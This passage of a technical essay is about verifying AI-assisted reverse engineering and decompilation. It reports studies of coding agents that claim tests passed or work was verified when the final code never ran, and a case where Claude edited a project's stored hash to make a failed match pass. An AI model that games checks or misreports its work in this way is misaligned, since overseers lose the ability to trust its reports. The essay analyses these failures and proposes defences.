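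The main drawback is the number of runs required. Testing 20 claims with five altered and five unaltered runs each takes 200 runs. The test is probably worth doing only for claims that support many others, and for systems that closely resemble a famous one.

### Did Claude read Bubble Bobble or remember it?

*We Pointed Claude at Raw Binary Files From 1986* describes an analysis that would have been a good candidate for this test. The author gave Claude 24 files copied from the chips of Bubble Bobble, a 1986 arcade game by Taito. In one afternoon, Claude described the processors and copy protection, extracted the graphics and drew all 100 levels. According to the article, Claude had "no context beyond their filenames". But Bubble Bobble is famous, and a model could recognise it from names like "a78-09.12" and "68705.bin" if they appeared in its training text.

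Claude does seem to have got some of the results by reading the files. It first searched the main processor's file for the levels and found nothing that fitted. It then found the platforms in a second file and the monsters in a third, and gave their exact positions in those files. If a script drew the levels from the data at those positions, the drawings came from the bytes, although Claude may have remembered where to look or what the values meant.

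At least one detail came from somewhere other than the chips. The article reports that every byte of the graphics had its bits inverted, "a Taito convention called ROMREGION_INVERT". That name is a constant in *romentry.h*, part of the source code of MAME, an emulator that runs old arcade games on modern computers. MAME's programmers, not Taito, chose the name, so Claude can't have read it from chips made in 1986. It may have come from Claude's training, a web search or the article's author, and the article doesn't include a log that would show which. The graphics may well be inverted, but the name is not evidence of that.

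The article's description of the levels is also inconsistent. It gives each level as a grid of 32 by 24 cells with 3 bits per cell, which takes 288 bytes, but puts the size at roughly 100 bytes. One bit per cell would take 96 bytes. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the description leaves out a step, and someone writing a level editor would need to know which.

An altered-input test could show how much Claude read. The tester would give the files neutral names, move a platform in the first level and ask Claude to draw the level again without web access. Claude read the data if its drawing shows the platform in the new position, and used its memory if it drew the well-known original. Finding the level data again without the original names would also be better evidence of reading than the first analysis, since Claude had mistaken River Raid for Centipede when it had no file name.

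### Tests that agents say they ran

A claim labelled as tested cites a test instead of a passage, so the reader needs to know that the test ran and that the result applies to the current version. Agents' own reports aren't reliable enough to confirm this. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%).

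In most such claims, the agent seems to overstate its work rather than invent a test. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and the agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 235 of them (69%), the agent overstated what its work had achieved, often after real edits and passing tests. It misreported the result of a check in 21, and misreported whether or when it did something, or what that action changed, in only 13. The sample includes only claims that users challenged, so the proportions may be different for errors that nobody noticed.

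In one session, the agent ran a code checker called Biome but kept only the output lines containing "Checked". The agent reported "All clean" after seeing that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. A later run found a formatting error and showed that the same summary line can appear alongside errors. In another session, the agent reported that a live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the previous version.

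*AgentSWE* (2026) gives clearer examples of tests that didn't cover the final work. The study asked agents to build other agents and compared their final reports with the logs. Six reports from the building tasks contained claims that the logs contradicted. In four of these, the agent said that code worked or that it had verified it, but the final version had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its finished program produced the required output in two cases, but the finished file differed from every version it had run.

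The logs didn't contradict any of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted failure or only partial success. Someone with limited time should therefore check the claims of success first.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) provides some evidence to the contrary. Claude Code and Codex CLI, the two coding agents whose tool use the study could track, ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps. Yet the study confirmed 13 cases across its four agents in which the final message claimed too much. Getting agents to run tests therefore doesn't ensure that they report the results accurately.

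A small case study shows that even a simple check can find errors. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) examined ten fixes that agents had reported in a working system, checking whether the code each report named existed and whether the program called it. Four of the ten failed this check, most often because the report gave the wrong location for the fix. Ten cases are far too few to estimate a general rate.

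### Why the tool should write the log

When a model reports a test, it writes a sentence that fits the rest of its account, and "all tests pass" fits most accounts of finished work. A test program records the result whether or not it fits that account. The tool that runs the test should therefore write the log directly, and the specification should link to that log instead of the model's summary.

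The log needs enough detail to rule out the mistakes above. The full output would have shown that the agent had filtered Biome's results. A hash of the tested file would have shown that GPT-5.6 Sol's final program had never run, and the version number would have shown that the health check was of the older service. The log should also contain the exact command and its exit code, a number that usually shows whether a program succeeded. If the agent passes the output through a filter, the exit code may belong to the filter, so the tool should record the test's output and exit code before any filtering.

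A script can then control the label, marking a claim as tested only if the log contains a pass for the current version of the file and removing the label when the file changes. The agent could still write the test and explain the result, but it couldn't apply the label.

Such logs also make automatic checking more useful, because a checker has little to compare a report with if the only record is the agent's own account. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in an agent's report with the record of the agent's work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims in the same material, the same model found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

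Even a complete log shows only that a test ran and what it returned. If an agent writes a script that prints "pass" regardless of what the file contains, the log will accurately record a pass, but that result won't support the claim.

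## Testing a guess before calling it established

A test of a guess has to give a different result if the guess is wrong. This is hard to arrange for a lost format, because the only files available are often the ones that suggested the guess.

### What 400 identical values can show

Bytes 14–15 of the weather-station header are zero in all 400 files, so the calculation for bytes 8–9 applies to them too. The same calculation gives a shortcut for any number of files.

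Let *p* be the share of all the files with something other than zero there, and *n* the number of files in a random sample. Setting the chance of seeing only zeros to 5% gives:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, which holds when *p* is small. For 400 files, this gives 3/400, or 0.75%, as before. If the true share were higher than that, fewer than one random sample in twenty would contain only zeros, so statisticians call 0.75% a 95% upper bound. The shortcut slightly overstates the bound when there are few files. For ten files, it gives 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%.

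A bound of 0.75% doesn't rule out rarer events. If the station set a fault warning once in 2,000 recordings, a random sample of 400 files would miss it about 82% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 files.

The bound fails when the files aren't independent draws. Suppose bytes 14–15 hold a setting that each owner chose once. If the 400 files came from five stations, they amount to five observations, and the exact bound is 45%. If every file dates from before a software update, the sample gives no bound for files written after it. People also tend to delete recordings that won't open, and those may be the ones with a fault warning. The specification should therefore state how many files, stations and software versions the sample covers.

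### Asking the original program

More files of the same kind may not help. A thousand more recordings with a 2 in bytes 8–9 still wouldn't show whether the 2 is a sensor count or a version number. An archive also tends to contain only valid files, which fit both the rule "only these 400 files are valid" and the rule "any file is valid". A file that the original program rejected would narrow down the possible rules, but people rarely keep those.

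If the station's display software turns up, the agent can make the file it needs by changing the 2 to a 3 in a copy of the original, then open it in the software. If the number counts sensors, the software should try to show a third set of readings. If it is a version number, the software may reject the file or show the same two sets as before.

Learning from whatever files exist is *passive learning*, and learning by choosing the inputs is *active learning*. Active learning has limits too, as Edward Moore showed in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). He considered a sealed machine with a finite number of internal states. An experimenter can only enter inputs and watch the outputs. For any finite set of experiments, there is another machine that would give the same outputs but differ on some untried input. To be sure of identifying the machine, the experimenter has to assume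 a maximum number of states.

Real programs do have states that nobody suspects. GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes a hidden minigame in Klonoa: Empire of Dreams, a 2001 Game Boy Advance game. To reach it, a player has to hold Up while using the five-button startup combination that opens the screen for clearing saved data, then press Select. Someone who only pressed buttons would have had no sign that the minigame was there, and it stayed hidden for 25 years until Claude Code found it during work on the game's code.

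Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, chooses inputs efficiently. It uses one kind of query to check whether the system accepts a particular input and another to check whether its current description of the system is right. If the description is wrong, the second query returns an input that shows the mistake.

Suppose the display software accepts only files with one settings block, S, followed by any number of data blocks, D, and L* has to work out this rule. L* tests an empty file and a file containing only D, and the software rejects both. It then adds S to the end of each. The software accepts S but rejects DS, so it must be in a different state after D than at the start. L* records these results in a table and treats two beginnings as leading to the same state until adding the same ending to both gives different results. Once the table is complete enough, L* proposes a description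 of the software. Each counterexample, a file that the description classifies wrongly, reveals at least one more state, so L* needs at most *n* proposals for a system with *n* states.

Running the old software can answer the first kind of question, but it can't confirm that a description is complete. One substitute is to test many random inputs. If the description and the software agree on all 3,000 random inputs, then by the earlier bound they probably differ on less than 0.1% of inputs drawn in the same way. But random button presses would almost never reach something like the Klonoa minigame, so a description could omit it and still pass. The other substitute is to assume a maximum number of hidden states and test systematically up to that number. With ten possible inputs, each extra state multiplies the number of tests by about ten.

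File formats fit this theory poorly because a program that has to store a four-byte length can be in more than four billion states from that field alone. People mostly use narrower tests for formats.

### Five practical tests

| Test | What a pass supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read files held back from the analysis | The layout fits more than the files the agent saw | Wrong names and units, and features absent from every file |
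| Account for every byte | The layout leaves no part of the file over | Wrong meanings, and large blocks simply marked "data" |
| Read a file and write it back unchanged | The description keeps everything needed to rebuild the file | Wrong names and units, and programs that merely copy the bytes |
| Open a changed file in the original program | How that program uses the changed field | Fields that the program ignores, and other versions of it |
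| Run the old and new systems on the same input | They behave alike on that input | Untried inputs, and effects that nobody compared |

For the first test, an agent could work from 300 recordings and run its finished reader on the other 100. If the reader fails and the agent corrects it, those 100 files have helped shape the guess, so the next version needs to be tested on new ones. Holding back all the files from one station is a harder test than holding back random files, because files from the same station share settings.

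Accounting for every byte is mainly useful for finding gaps. The first layout of the World of Warships file accounted for every byte, but 97% of them were in an unmapped region.

The third test is a *round trip*, in which the program reads a file, writes it out again and compares the two. It catches missing padding, fields in the wrong order and data the program dropped while reading. It can't catch the wheel-sensor mistake, because a program that reads 700, calls it km/h and writes 700 again produces an identical file. Converting the number to another unit doesn't help, since converting it back cancels the error. The test is stronger if the program calculates lengths and checksums from the data instead of copying them, because a wrong rule for the length would then produce a different file.

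Unlike the first three tests, opening a changed file in the original program can reveal what the changed data means. The tester should write down the expected result first. As in the altered-input test, the tester should also update any checksum and try an unchanged copy.

### Comparing old and new code

The fifth test, a *differential test*, is only as good as its inputs. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) examines AI systems that turn machine code back into the programming language C. Researchers usually judge these systems by whether the recovered code compiles and passes the tests supplied with each function. Liu and colleagues added many more inputs with a fuzzer, a tool that generates inputs and keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code. They then ran the original and recovered functions on the same inputs.

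Of 12,133 recovered functions that passed every supplied test, 4.9% behaved differently from the original on new inputs. In 77% of those cases, the function gave a different output without crashing, so a user would have seen nothing wrong.

One function, `decode6`, finds a position in a grid divided into bands six columns wide, with a narrower band at the end. It came with ten tests, none of which reached the last band. Two AI systems, SK2Decompile and LLM4Decompile, produced versions that passed all ten. On 100 generated inputs, SK2Decompile's version was right 70 times and LLM4Decompile's 66 times. SK2Decompile had merged two values that differ only in the last band. Both versions passed the original tests because those tests covered only a narrow range of small numbers. A version that was wrong on 30% of the generated inputs would have had about a 3% chance of passing ten tests drawn from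 them at random.

Rewriting decompiled code can make it more likely to compile but less likely to behave like the original. On 291 functions from public code libraries, 75% of the output from Ghidra, a conventional decompiler, compiled, and 74% matched the original's behaviour on every input. After LLM4Decompile rewrote Ghidra's output, 90% compiled but only 62% matched.

Ghidra leaves visible placeholders where it can't work something out, while the AI systems tend to fill them in. Among recovered library functions that compiled, 53% behaved differently from the original when the system had introduced a field, type or function call, compared with 20% when it hadn't. This doesn't prove that the inventions caused the differences, because the systems may invent more in harder functions, which may also be easier to get wrong. But it is consistent with the argument for leaving unknowns in a specification.

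Liu and colleagues also tested functions with known security faults. LLM4Decompile produced 183 versions that compiled, and 25 of them did not crash on the input that crashed the original. A specification of what the old program does has to include its faults, whatever the programmers intended, so a missing crash is a mistake even if it looks like an improvement.

A differential test also depends on what the tester compares. Liu and colleagues checked the returned value and the changes that each function made to shared data. This exposed some versions that crashed as the original did but changed something else. Their inputs left about a tenth of the lines in the library functions untested, so the true rate of agreement could be lower than the measured one.

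### Matching decompilation

*Matching decompilation* does not require choosing test inputs. Someone writes source code, compiles it with the original compiler and settings, and compares the machine instructions with those of the original program. If the instructions are identical, both versions behave the same on every input, provided they use the same data and call the same functions. Schulte, Ruchti and colleagues point out in *Evolving Exact Decompilation* (2018) that this includes unintended behaviour.

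No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike, as Bi, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Echo*, but a computer can easily compare their compiled instructions. This comparison exposes mistakes that ordinary tests miss. In one example, a model treated a character as a signed number when the original program treated it as unsigned. The two versions give the same result for plain English letters, much like the integer types that Claude confused in Leith's study, but their compiled instructions differ whatever the input. The Echo system feeds such differences back to a model as hints, and it found 2.43 times as many exact matches as the best competing system.

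The person doing the work also has to identify the compiler. The Klonoa project ruled out two candidates because they were released after the game. It then tried agbcc, which many games for the same console used, and simple functions compiled with it matched the game's code. The project had inferred the compiler from release dates and common practice, and the matches tested that inference.

Chris Lewis, in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, describes a longer project on Snowboard Kids 2, a 1999 racing game. He first chose each function himself and brought in AI agents when he got stuck. He then let Claude work unattended on one function after another, starting with the easiest. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, he projected that about 79% of the functions would be matchable.

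Lewis's *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* reports that the share of matched code rose from about 25% to 58% before progress slowed. Showing Claude similar functions it had already matched helped raise the share to about 75%, where progress stalled again. Lewis thought this might be the limit. A later post, *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled*, reports that every function now matches, after more work by volunteers and newer models.

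A controlled test found a match rate similar to the one at which Lewis stalled. GambiConf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with conventional tools on 60 functions from two other games, three times each. On average, 74% matched. All three runs had the same outcome for 53 of the 60 functions, so failures depended mostly on the function rather than on chance.

A partial match is much weaker evidence than a full one. *Matching Decompilation as a Verifier-Guided Task for Human-Centered Coding Agents* proposes a system that accepts a change only when it improves the comparison score. Lewis's experience suggests some caution about this rule. He gave Claude a tool that makes millions of small random changes to code that almost matches, and the tool could raise the score by deleting a function call that the original needed. Claude then treated the tool's odd code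 as a clue, and Lewis eventually removed the tool.

### What a full match leaves open

Lewis gives the example of a short matched function that takes a number, raises it to four if it is smaller, and passes it on. The match establishes that the function does this, but not why the minimum is four or what the number represents.

A match can't confirm guessed names or comments either. Many functions in the finished Snowboard Kids 2 project still have generated names, and Lewis mentions in *Snowboard Kids 2 is Recompiled* that a field someone needs may still be called `unk78C`. A placeholder like that at least shows that the name is unknown. If an agent renamed the field "boostTimer", the game would compile to the same instructions whether or not the name was right.

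Watching the program run can improve the names. In the Klonoa project, Claude used an emulator to follow a number in the game's memory and found that it fell whenever the character took damage. Claude wrote that this matched the game's "signature mechanic" of dropping a dream stone when hit, but Klonoa has no such mechanic. Claude apparently borrowed the idea from the Sonic games, where the character drops rings. Claude had tested only that the number falls with damage, not that it counts dream stones.

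The original source code also remains an inference, because different source code can compile to the same instructions. Programmers call code a *fake match* when it produces the right instructions but the original developers are unlikely to have written it. Such code may contain loops that run only once, or commands that force a value into a particular part of the processor. In the extreme case, someone could paste the original machine instructions into a C function, which would match perfectly without helping anyone understand it better.

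A fake match is still good evidence of how the code behaves under the original compiler, but poor evidence of how the developers organised the program. Code that relies on a compiler's quirks may also behave differently under another compiler. Lewis looks for simple code that a developer of the time would plausibly have written. This is a sensible guide, but it relies on judgment, so the specification shouldn't present the resulting code as the recovered original.

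Agents also cheat on the comparison. When Claude couldn't match one function, it changed the stored hash that the project used to check its work against the original game. Lewis had to undo all the later work, and then blocked edits to the hash. In the Klonoa project, Claude made its own version of the compiler, and the project's author believed at first that the game might have used an unknown early version. More experienced people dismissed the idea. A match is convincing only if the agent can't change the original, the compiler or the comparison.

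### Fidelity probes for written requirements

Nobody can compile a specification written in ordinary English. Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026), in *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, check one by asking questions about it. Each *fidelity probe* is a question about what the program does, paired with an answer from the code. The method works as follows:

1. A model reads the code and writes a question and a reference answer. For example, it asks which discount applies to an order of exactly 1,000, and the code gives 15%.
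2. In a separate call, a model answers the question from the specification alone. It quotes the passage it used and says whether the specification contains enough information.
3. Another call compares the two answers. If they are equivalent, the result is an *agreement*.
4. If they differ and the specification did seem to answer the question, the result is a *contradiction*, for instance when the specification says 20%. If the information was missing or unclear, the result is a *gap*.

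The fidelity score is the share of agreements. A model uses the contradictions and gaps to revise the specification, and the cycle repeats with new questions. A separate set of questions, which the revising model never sees, stays fixed throughout to measure progress.

Erata and colleagues tried this on CardDemo, a sample credit-card system that Amazon Web Services publishes. They used 15 programs in COBOL, with about 12,000 lines in total, and 911 held-out questions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions, judged the answers and revised the specifications. The results before and after seven revisions were:

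| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 535 (0.587) | 806 (0.885) |
| Contradictions | 120 | 46 |
| Gaps | 256 | 59 |

The three counts are more useful than the score alone. The official documentation for Redis, a widely used database, scored 0.58 on its own set of questions, about the same as the first CardDemo specifications. But only 13 of its 600 answers (2%) were contradictions, compared with 13% for CardDemo. The problem for Redis users would mostly be missing information, some of it left out on purpose, and CardDemo users would run into wrong information more often than they would.

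#### Why the score levels off

Each revision repairs some failures and breaks some answers that were right. Let *F* be the current score, π the share of failing questions that a revision repairs, and *r* the share of agreeing questions that it breaks. The next score is:

(1 − *r*) × *F* + π × (1 − *F*)

The score stops changing when the repairs equal the losses, so that π × (1 − *F*) = *r* × *F*. Solving for *F* gives:

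*F* = π / (π + *r*)

Erata and colleagues calculated these rates for 13 of the programs, leaving out two that depend heavily on other programs. The first revision repaired 204 of 322 failures (63.4%) and broke 24 of 463 agreements (5.2%). At those rates, repairs and new failures would cancel out at a score of 0.634 / (0.634 + 0.052), or about 0.92. The score was 0.935 before the last revision, which repaired 19 of the 51 remaining failures but broke 21 of 734 agreements, lowering the score slightly.

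The balance point depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so either halving the breakage or doubling the repairs in the last revision would raise it from about 0.93 to 0.96. Reducing breakage might be easier, because the revising model returns the whole document each time and its edits could be limited to the passages in question. The formula can explain a revision after the fact but can't predict the next one, because the repair rate varied between 24% and 63%.

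#### How much the probes contributed

Erata and colleagues compared the full method with three simpler ones, using the same 911 questions:

| Method | Final score |
|---|---|
| One revision using the probes | 0.784 |
| Seven revisions from the source code, without probes | 0.817 |
| Seven revisions with new probes each time | 0.885 |
| Seven revisions with the same probes each time | 0.908 |

Telling the model which answers were wrong seems to work better than telling it to look for problems itself. The case for using new questions in each round is weaker. The version that reused the same questions had the highest held-out score, although Erata and colleagues say that reusing them "overfits" because this version did 3.7 percentage points better on the reused questions than on the held-out ones. They ran each method only once, so the order of the top two could be due to chance.

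The sampling error is hard to state because the 911 questions may not be independent. If they were, the formula would give a margin of about 4.5 percentage points either way. But some programs share a requirements document, so one bad passage can affect several answers. The same problem arises with 400 recordings from five stations, since recordings from the same station may not be independent either.

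#### What human reviewers found

An expert checked a sample of the results against the source code, confirming or overruling an AI's draft judgments. Of 120 reference answers, 119 were correct. The model's verdicts were less reliable, with 93 of 120 correct for the first specifications and 109 for the last. In some of the early errors, the model recognised a problem but confused a contradiction with a gap. If those verdicts count as correct, the total for the first specifications rises to 105.

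The edits are more worrying, since 5 of the 30 in the sample added something false. A separate example shows how such an edit can raise the score. In CardDemo, a user who leaves the administration menu goes to the sign-on screen, and the specification correctly described this. The reference answer described a shared routine that returns users to the screen they came from, but left out an earlier line that sets the destination to the sign-on screen. The method recorded a contradiction and changed the specification to match the wrong answer, which changed the verdict to an agreement.

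Specialists also disagreed about what counts as a problem. Three of them judged 24 questions from a later run, and the majority dismissed eight as technical noise. Five specialists then reviewed 24 reported problems. A majority accepted 15 and rejected seven, and the vote was tied on two. Overall, their agreement was little better than chance. They mostly agreed about data and rules but split over menus and screens, which a company may plan to replace.

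An audit of another company's system provides more independent support, because professional analysts reviewed the requirements without contact with the researchers. Failed probes pointed to 33 of the 43 requirements that the analysts had flagged (77%) and to 45% of those they hadn't. The audit wasn't exhaustive, so some of that 45% may have been faulty too, but a team that followed every failed probe would have to review many requirements.

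#### The reliance on model judges

Claude Opus 4.6 did every job in the main experiment, so its scores could have been biased toward its own habits. Erata and colleagues had two other models judge the first three revisions on the smaller set of programs. The gain was 31.6 percentage points with Opus as judge, and 25.5 and 27.3 with the others. The improvement therefore doesn't depend only on Opus's scoring, though Opus had still written all the questions and reference answers.

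The judging instructions also allow a general statement that the program checks a limit to count as equivalent to the exact limit. A specification could therefore get credit without containing the number, even though that number is the rule in the billing program. Human reviewers may miss such errors too. In the later run, a model-based check reported that one reference answer confused 500 with 501, which no human reviewer had flagged.

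Agreement means a model's reading of the specification matches a model's reading of the code. Neither model ran the program, so a claim that passes a probe is still inferred. Probes are more useful for finding claims to test than for establishing them. If a probe covers an order of exactly 1,000, for example, someone can enter that order in the old system and record the discount.

### When an inferred claim may become tested

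A writer can change the label from inferred to tested when four conditions hold:

1. Before the test, someone wrote down what the claim predicts and what at least one rival explanation predicts instead.
2. The test used something that hadn't shaped the guess, such as a held-back file or a new run of the original program. A full match of machine code also qualifies, because it compares every instruction.
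3. The prediction came true, and the tool that ran the test wrote the log.
4. The claim covers only the versions, inputs and properties for which the test could have shown it to be wrong.

The claim about the length in bytes 4–7 already meets the first condition, because its record gives both predictions for a file with two recordings. If such a file turns up and the number in those bytes covers both recordings, the claim counts as tested for that version of the format.

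The claim that bytes 10–13 count seconds is still an inference. The gaps between recordings match the logbook, but nobody wrote down a prediction before comparing them. If another logbook is found, the agent can predict its gaps from the files before anyone opens it. If the bytes counted minutes, the gaps would be sixty times as long, so the test could fail. The result would still depend on the assumption that the new logbook belongs to this station.

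Narrowing the claim is the condition people are most likely to skip. If changing the 2 to a 3 makes the display software show a third set of readings, the tested claim is that this version of the software reads bytes 8–9 as the number of sensors. The station that wrote the files may have had other software, and a later version may have used the bytes differently.

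## How people and AI agents respond to the labels

An accurate label makes a difference only if it changes the code a developer writes. No experiment seems to have compared developers given a labelled specification with developers given the same text without labels. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who reverse-engineer programs with a model's help, people who read headlines or AI answers, and coding agents that work from written instructions.

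### When a model fills in the names

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) had 24 novices and 24 self-described experts reverse-engineer two small compiled programs, each with 26 functions and a protected secret. Participants could read the code but not run it. Everyone had a language model for one program and worked on the other without one. The model, GPT-4o unless people chose another, could summarise functions, suggest names, write comments and look for security faults. Participants then explained in writing how to get the secret, and two researchers scored the explanations from 0 to 8.

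With the model, the novices' score per minute rose by about 98%, and they were no longer measurably slower than the experts. The experts showed no significant gain. In *Can Developers Prompt?*, a 2024 experiment, AI-written documentation similarly helped inexperienced developers understand code, but its effect on professionals was mixed.

People who used the model also ended up with more names, types and comments in the code. The abstract reports an increase of at least 66%, but the averages in the paper (from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices) give 56% and 63%. Only the additions that people wrote themselves, not the model's, had a detectable link to how well they understood the program. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces a person to commit to a view of what the function does. The effect could also run the other way, since a function is easier to name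 once someone understands it. People who read the model's summary and then renamed the function themselves tended to understand more per minute.

The study didn't compare labelled suggestions with unlabelled ones, so it can't show whether labels would have helped. But it suggests that filling every blank with a plausible name adds little. A specification could keep a neutral name such as `field_8` for bytes 8–9 of the weather-station header and put "format version (recalled)" beside it. A developer who needs the field would then have to decide whether to accept the suggestion.

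False suggestions were rare, but three people reported a security fault that didn't exist after the model suggested it, and they spent more than three times the average time on the functions concerned. The paper found misunderstandings in 20 of 96 explanations, and half of those came from people working without the model. It therefore doesn't support the claim, in a summary by EURECOM, one of the institutions behind the study, that the model's suggestions led to false hypotheses in about 20% of sessions.

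Today's models are much stronger. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave the same two programs to nine models working alone. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point of the best human group or beat it, so experts might gain more from a current model than they did in the first study.

### What readers infer from a missing label

Labelling some claims can change how people read the others. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, studied this with political headlines from social media. In their second experiment, 1,568 people each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and said which they would consider sharing. One group saw no labels. Another saw a red FALSE stamp on 12 of the false headlines. A third group also saw a TRUE stamp on 12 of the true ones. The shares of false headlines that people would consider passing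 on were:

| Stamps in use | False headlines with a stamp | False headlines without a stamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.8% |
| FALSE only | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| FALSE and TRUE | 13.7% | 26.9% |

The FALSE stamp made people less willing to share the headlines that carried it, but more willing to share false headlines without one. Pennycook and colleagues call this the *implied truth effect*. When they asked the second group about the unstamped headlines, 38% said someone had checked and verified them.

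The inference is partly reasonable. The researchers had told this group that an unstamped headline was either true or unchecked. Of the 20 unstamped headlines, 16 were true, so a headline without a stamp had an 80% chance of being true, compared with 50% before. In general, if a share *p* of all statements is true and checkers catch a share *c* of the false ones, the chance that an unmarked statement is true is:

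*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

With *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.75, this gives 0.8. In the third group, 4 true and 4 false headlines had no stamp, so a missing stamp gave no information and the chance that the headline was true stayed at 50%.

The same arithmetic can mislead someone reading a specification. Suppose that 80 of every 100 claims are right, and that a reviewer marks three quarters of the wrong ones, and none of the right ones, as doubtful. Of the first 100 claims, 85 have no mark, and 80 of those (94%) are right. If the reviewer then runs out of time, the next 100 claims all have no mark, but only 80% of them are right, and the reader can't see where the reviewer stopped.

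Marking only a few doubtful claims could do more harm than good. In the group that saw only FALSE stamps, a stamp lowered sharing by 13.7 percentage points, and a missing stamp raised it by 6.4. If *t* is the share of false headlines with a stamp, the two effects cancel when 13.7 × *t* = 6.4 × (1 − *t*), or *t* ≈ 32%. Below that share, the stamps would increase the sharing of false headlines overall. The true threshold could be lower, because a missing stamp may have less effect when readers know that most headlines are unchecked.

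The exact figures won't apply to specifications, because developers have more reason to check a file format than a headline, and "inferred" is a much milder warning than "FALSE". But the effect depends on a simple inference about what a missing label means, which developers can also make.

The experiment supports labelling every claim or saying what a missing label means, but it can't separate the effects of the two. The third group saw TRUE stamps and also learned that unstamped headlines were unchecked, and either could have removed the effect. One drawback was that people in that group were less willing to share true headlines without a stamp (35.2%, compared with about 41% when there were no stamps). A specification that treats unlabelled claims as recalled will probably have the same drawback.

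### Citations and confidence colours

A status label normally comes with a source, and people tend to trust text that has sources whether or not they check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the links were random ones taken from other people's questions.

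Citations raised trust even when they were random, although valid ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. People checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and checking meant only hovering over the citation number to see the web address. When people did check, they trusted answers with random citations no more than answers with none.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) studied 4,927 people in the United States who read AI answers to nine search questions. References raised their trust by the same amount whether they were valid or invented. A specification full of file positions and run numbers could therefore look reliable before anyone has opened a file, which is a good reason to have a script check that the sources exist.

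Li and Aral also tested a design that colours the text by the model's confidence, with orange for low and green for high. The colouring made people less trusting of the answer and less willing to share it, even when they saw green as well as orange. People also spent less time on the coloured answers, which suggests that a label may not prompt readers to investigate.

However, the experiment measured trust in the whole answer, and lower trust is an improvement when the answer is wrong. The researchers also designed the colours to be independent of the information, so readers couldn't have used them to separate right statements from wrong ones. A status label such as "inferred from H3" gives a developer more information than an orange warning, because it identifies which observation to look at. It is still an open question whether developers would look at it.

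### What agents do with doubtful text

Language models can do worse with a wrong description of code than with none. In 2024, Macke and Doyle had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write tests for 164 short Python functions. Without comments, 78.5% of GPT-4's tests passed, and correct comments made no significant difference. When the comments came from a different function, GPT-4's pass rate fell to 68.1%. GPT-3.5's pass rate fell from 44.7% to 22.1%. Deleting some of the correct comments at random had little effect.

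These are old models, and a comment from an unrelated function is a cruder mistake than a plausible guess about a version number. Later work also suggests that good documentation can help more than this experiment implies. In *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026), a model predicted what functions would return with 12.8–24.5% higher accuracy when the documentation was accurate and complete than when it was weaker. That study didn't compare good documentation with none, so both results can be true. They support fully documenting what is known in a reconstruction and leaving the rest as unknown.

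Coding agents now start every job by reading such text in files like AGENTS.md, which describe a project and give instructions. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four combinations of agent and model on 438 programming tasks, with and without these files. The files did not significantly change how many tasks the agents completed, but they raised the average cost by more than 20%. Agents followed the specific instructions well and gained nothing from general overviews of the project. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) takes this as some support for short rules that each prevent a particular failure.

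But agents also follow instructions that are wrong. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents followed an instruction over the code that contradicted it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a serious case in which the existing code stored money as whole cents, but an old rule specified floating-point numbers, which can't represent most decimal amounts exactly. Agents followed the rule, so their code could introduce small rounding errors into the accounts. The paper proposes adding one sentence to tell agents to follow the existing code when it and the documentation disagree.

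That sentence suits a reconstruction, where the artifacts should take precedence over the specification, but it helps only if the agent notices that the two disagree. Doria and colleagues found that strong agents jump around a program, collect a lot of code and rarely return to what they have already read. When the agents got code with more of its meaning intact, they fetched less of it and understood it no less well, because that code was accurate. If a specification reads well but contains guesses, an agent could likewise read less and miss the bytes that would correct them.

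None of these studies tested whether agents treat a hedged claim differently from a plain one. An experiment could test this with three copies of the weather-station specification that all say bytes 8–9 give the format version. One copy would label the claim as observed, one would label it as recalled, and one would leave it unlabeled. Each agent would get one copy and a recording from a station with three sensors, in which those bytes hold a 3, and would write a program to read the files. The label works if agents question the claim more often when it is labeled "recalled", but not if they write much the same program from all three copies. A fourth copy could replace the label with an instruction to check the claim first.

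Until someone runs that test, it is safer to turn the labels into instructions, since agents are known to follow those. For the weather station, they might be:

> Before writing code that depends on a claim marked inferred or recalled, check the claim against the recordings. If the recordings can't settle it, stop and report the claim's number. If the specification and the recordings disagree, follow the recordings and report the difference.

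### Putting gaps where the reader has to act

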